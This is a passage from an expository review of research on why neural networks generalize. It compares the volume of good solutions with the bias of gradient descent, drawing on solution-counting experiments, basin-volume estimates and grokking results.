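| More width | Mostly unchanged | Improves |
| More depth | Falls | Falls or stays the same |

The chance that a random network fits the data stayed constant with width but fell with depth. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found networks with larger margins as width grew. They attribute the harm of depth to the architecture, since depth harmed random networks too. They do not claim that depth hurts when there is more data.

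*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in matrix completion by factorization, the answer depends on the width and number of the factors. Guess and Check generalizes worse as the factors get wider, and gradient descent is then provably better. Guess and Check improves as the number of factors grows.

Basic facts about random matrices may explain this. When two random factors are very wide, the entries of their product are nearly independent, so fitting the known entries reveals almost nothing about the missing ones. A product of many random factors of fixed width is usually close to rank 1, so most guesses have low rank, like a typical hidden matrix. Gradient descent from small weights tends to find low rank even with two wide factors.

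In this theory, depth has the opposite effect from the one Peleg and Hein measured on images. Low rank is the right simplification for matrix completion but may not be for classifying digits, so whether the volume of good solutions grows with depth depends on the task as well as the architecture.

### Counting solutions without guessing them

Pakman and colleagues reached larger training sets with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. They used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The goal is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The algorithm starts with equal estimates for all combinations and then repeats four steps:

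1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between 3 and 9 in these experiments.
2. Measure the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1.

Step 3 steers the random walk toward combinations that seem rare, and step 4 makes it less likely to return to those it has visited often. Each time the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f by its square root, stopping when f is almost 1. The estimates are then proportional to the true counts, because the correction in step 3 produces equal visits only when they are.

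They ran the algorithm on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. The base network has 75,958 weights, the deeper one 76,282 and the wider one 151,862. The longest run took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls rapidly on both sides of a peak, so one chosen at random almost always has a test accuracy near the peak.

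The table shows how many percentage points full-batch gradient training gained over this typical random solution.

| Network and data | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MNIST | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Deeper, MNIST | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Wider, MNIST | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Base, Fashion-MNIST | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Deeper, Fashion-MNIST | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Wider, Fashion-MNIST | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

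With full batches, the lead shrank as data increased in every row except the one for the deeper network on MNIST. There it rose again between 300 and 600 images, though the accuracy of gradient training varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. With small batches, the lead rose between 300 and 600 images in three of the six rows.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. Gradient training's lead in accuracy over random solutions may exaggerate this trend, because there is less room for improvement when accuracy is higher. For the base network on MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether gradient training loses its advantage as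 data accumulate depends partly on the data set and on how we measure the advantage.

Random solutions still reach most of the accuracy of gradient training. With 600 MNIST images, the typical random solution of the base network scored 75.0%, compared with 10% for guessing, and gradient training scored 88.5%. Full-batch training did better than small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the gain over random solutions did not come from gradient noise.

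These results may not carry over to ordinary networks. The loss has no Hessian when weights can only be 1 or −1, so the experiment compares gradient training with volume and does not test curvature. The gradient method also has to keep a real-valued copy of each weight and use its sign, which may make it weaker than ordinary training.

Entao Yang, Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used real-valued weights and reached a more favorable conclusion about volume. They estimated entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss and test accuracy, by adapting methods for simulating molecules. On four tasks, the highest-entropy solutions at low training loss generally had higher test accuracy than those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

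Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why their results differ from Peleg and Hein's. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Entao Yang and colleagues trained on only 250 MNIST images, a smaller set than two of the three that Pakman and colleagues used. The network of Yang and colleagues also had only 362 parameters, about 1.4 per image, while the base network of Pakman and colleagues had about 127 per image at 600 images. With so few spare parameters, the data may rule out most bad solutions. This would also fit the weaker advantage in wide networks, but no experiment has varied the amount of data and the number of parameters per image separately.

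Pakman and colleagues also question how much volume explains by itself. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions occupy a large volume mostly restates what needs explaining. They attribute this volume to simplicity bias, the tendency of simple functions to take up more parameter space than complex ones. Good solutions then occupy a large volume when the true rule is simple for the architecture.

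### The basin around a trained network

Huang and colleagues also developed a way to measure the basin around one minimum. They move from the minimum in a random direction until the loss reaches a threshold and record the distance r. With n parameters, the basin's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

This average depends almost entirely on the directions in which the basin extends farthest. With 10,000 parameters, a direction in which it extends 1% farther counts about 10⁴³ times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the longest directions, so the estimate is much too small. The estimate also leaves out points that a straight line of low loss doesn't connect to the minimum, such as the far parts of a curved valley.

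Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They identified these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps. Instead of using a loss threshold, they defined the region as the networks whose output probabilities stay, on average, within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the trained network's. They weighted the region by the distribution of starting weights, so the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in it.

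For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, this probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or a factor of roughly 400 billion per parameter. A random search would never find such a model, so training needs the gradient to reach any solution, and volume can only help explain which one it reaches.

Scherlis and Belrose trained a ConvNeXt image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without a "poison" term, which rewards the network for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss, but it generalized worse and its region was smaller. This agrees with the volume hypothesis and with earlier results of Huang and colleagues on small networks. But SGD would not ordinarily produce a poisoned network, so the test shows only that volume can rule out some very bad solutions.

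Volume is a poor guide to quality during training. Pythia's region shrank steadily as the model learned, because a model that has learned more needs more precisely set weights. The poisoned ConvNeXt had a larger region than the unpoisoned one for much of training. Its region became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, when the model began to overfit.

Where SGD ends up depends on how many starting points lead to each solution, and neither kind of volume measures that exactly. Runs from a large part of parameter space can end in the same small low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the number of starting points directly by following small regions of starting weights through training.

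### Minima found with more data

The loss landscape often contains a solution that generalizes better than the one SGD finds. For example, a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it solves the 60-image problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compared such solutions with those that training on the small set alone finds.

The experiments measured basin volume with the method of Huang and colleagues, using 500 random directions and a loss threshold of 0.1 for images. Networks trained on more data had much smaller basins on the loss computed from the small set, but they generalized far better. A fully connected network reached 97.7% test accuracy on MNIST when trained on all the images and 67.5% when trained on 0.1% of them. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 75.5% and 23.0%, respectively.

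Among these solutions of one small problem, the larger basin generalizes worse, which contradicts the generalization claim if we measure flatness by volume. The result still supports the volume hypothesis as a claim about selection, because training on the small set ended in the larger basin. Fitting the small set very confidently could also enlarge a basin, just as it can make a network look flat. The ordering was the same with other thresholds, but this does not rule out an effect of confidence.

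Almost every basin shrank as the training set grew. For the MNIST network, the largest distance to the edge of the basin was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18. With a thousand times as many examples, about 28% of the distance remains, which in a network with 100,000 parameters reduces the volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵,⁰⁰⁰. The basins around minima that fit only the small training set shrink fastest, and they vanish when the loss at their centers passes the threshold. A basin that used to be relatively small then becomes the largest one left, and training finds its minimum.

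An algorithm that simply looked for small basins would find mostly bad solutions. The researchers also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some wrongly labeled images added, then measured the basins on the correct images. These basins were usually much smaller than those of ordinary networks, even when the wrong labels made up only about 3% of the training set, and the networks generalized worse.

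The relation between volume and selection did not hold in two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97. Once there was enough training data, adding more sometimes led training to larger minima, though the differences in size were about as large as those between random seeds. The researchers suggest that many small minima of similar quality may together fill more space than a few large ones, as in the imaginary case of 10,000 good minima. This explanation could reconcile the results with the hypothesis about total volume, but measurements of single basins cannot test it.

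The arithmetic task also shows grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, test accuracy rose dramatically and basin volume fell steadily, while the training loss hardly changed. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) nevertheless found that generalizing solutions have an entropy advantage in grokking, and that this advantage is larger than earlier work had reported in other tasks. Its explanation is that gradient methods "cool" the parameters too quickly and trap them in solutions that do not generalize, much as a liquid that cools too fast turns to glass instead of forming a crystal. Both results can hold if each generalizing solution has a small basin but there are very many of them. In that case, gradient training at first misses the part of parameter space where most solutions lie.
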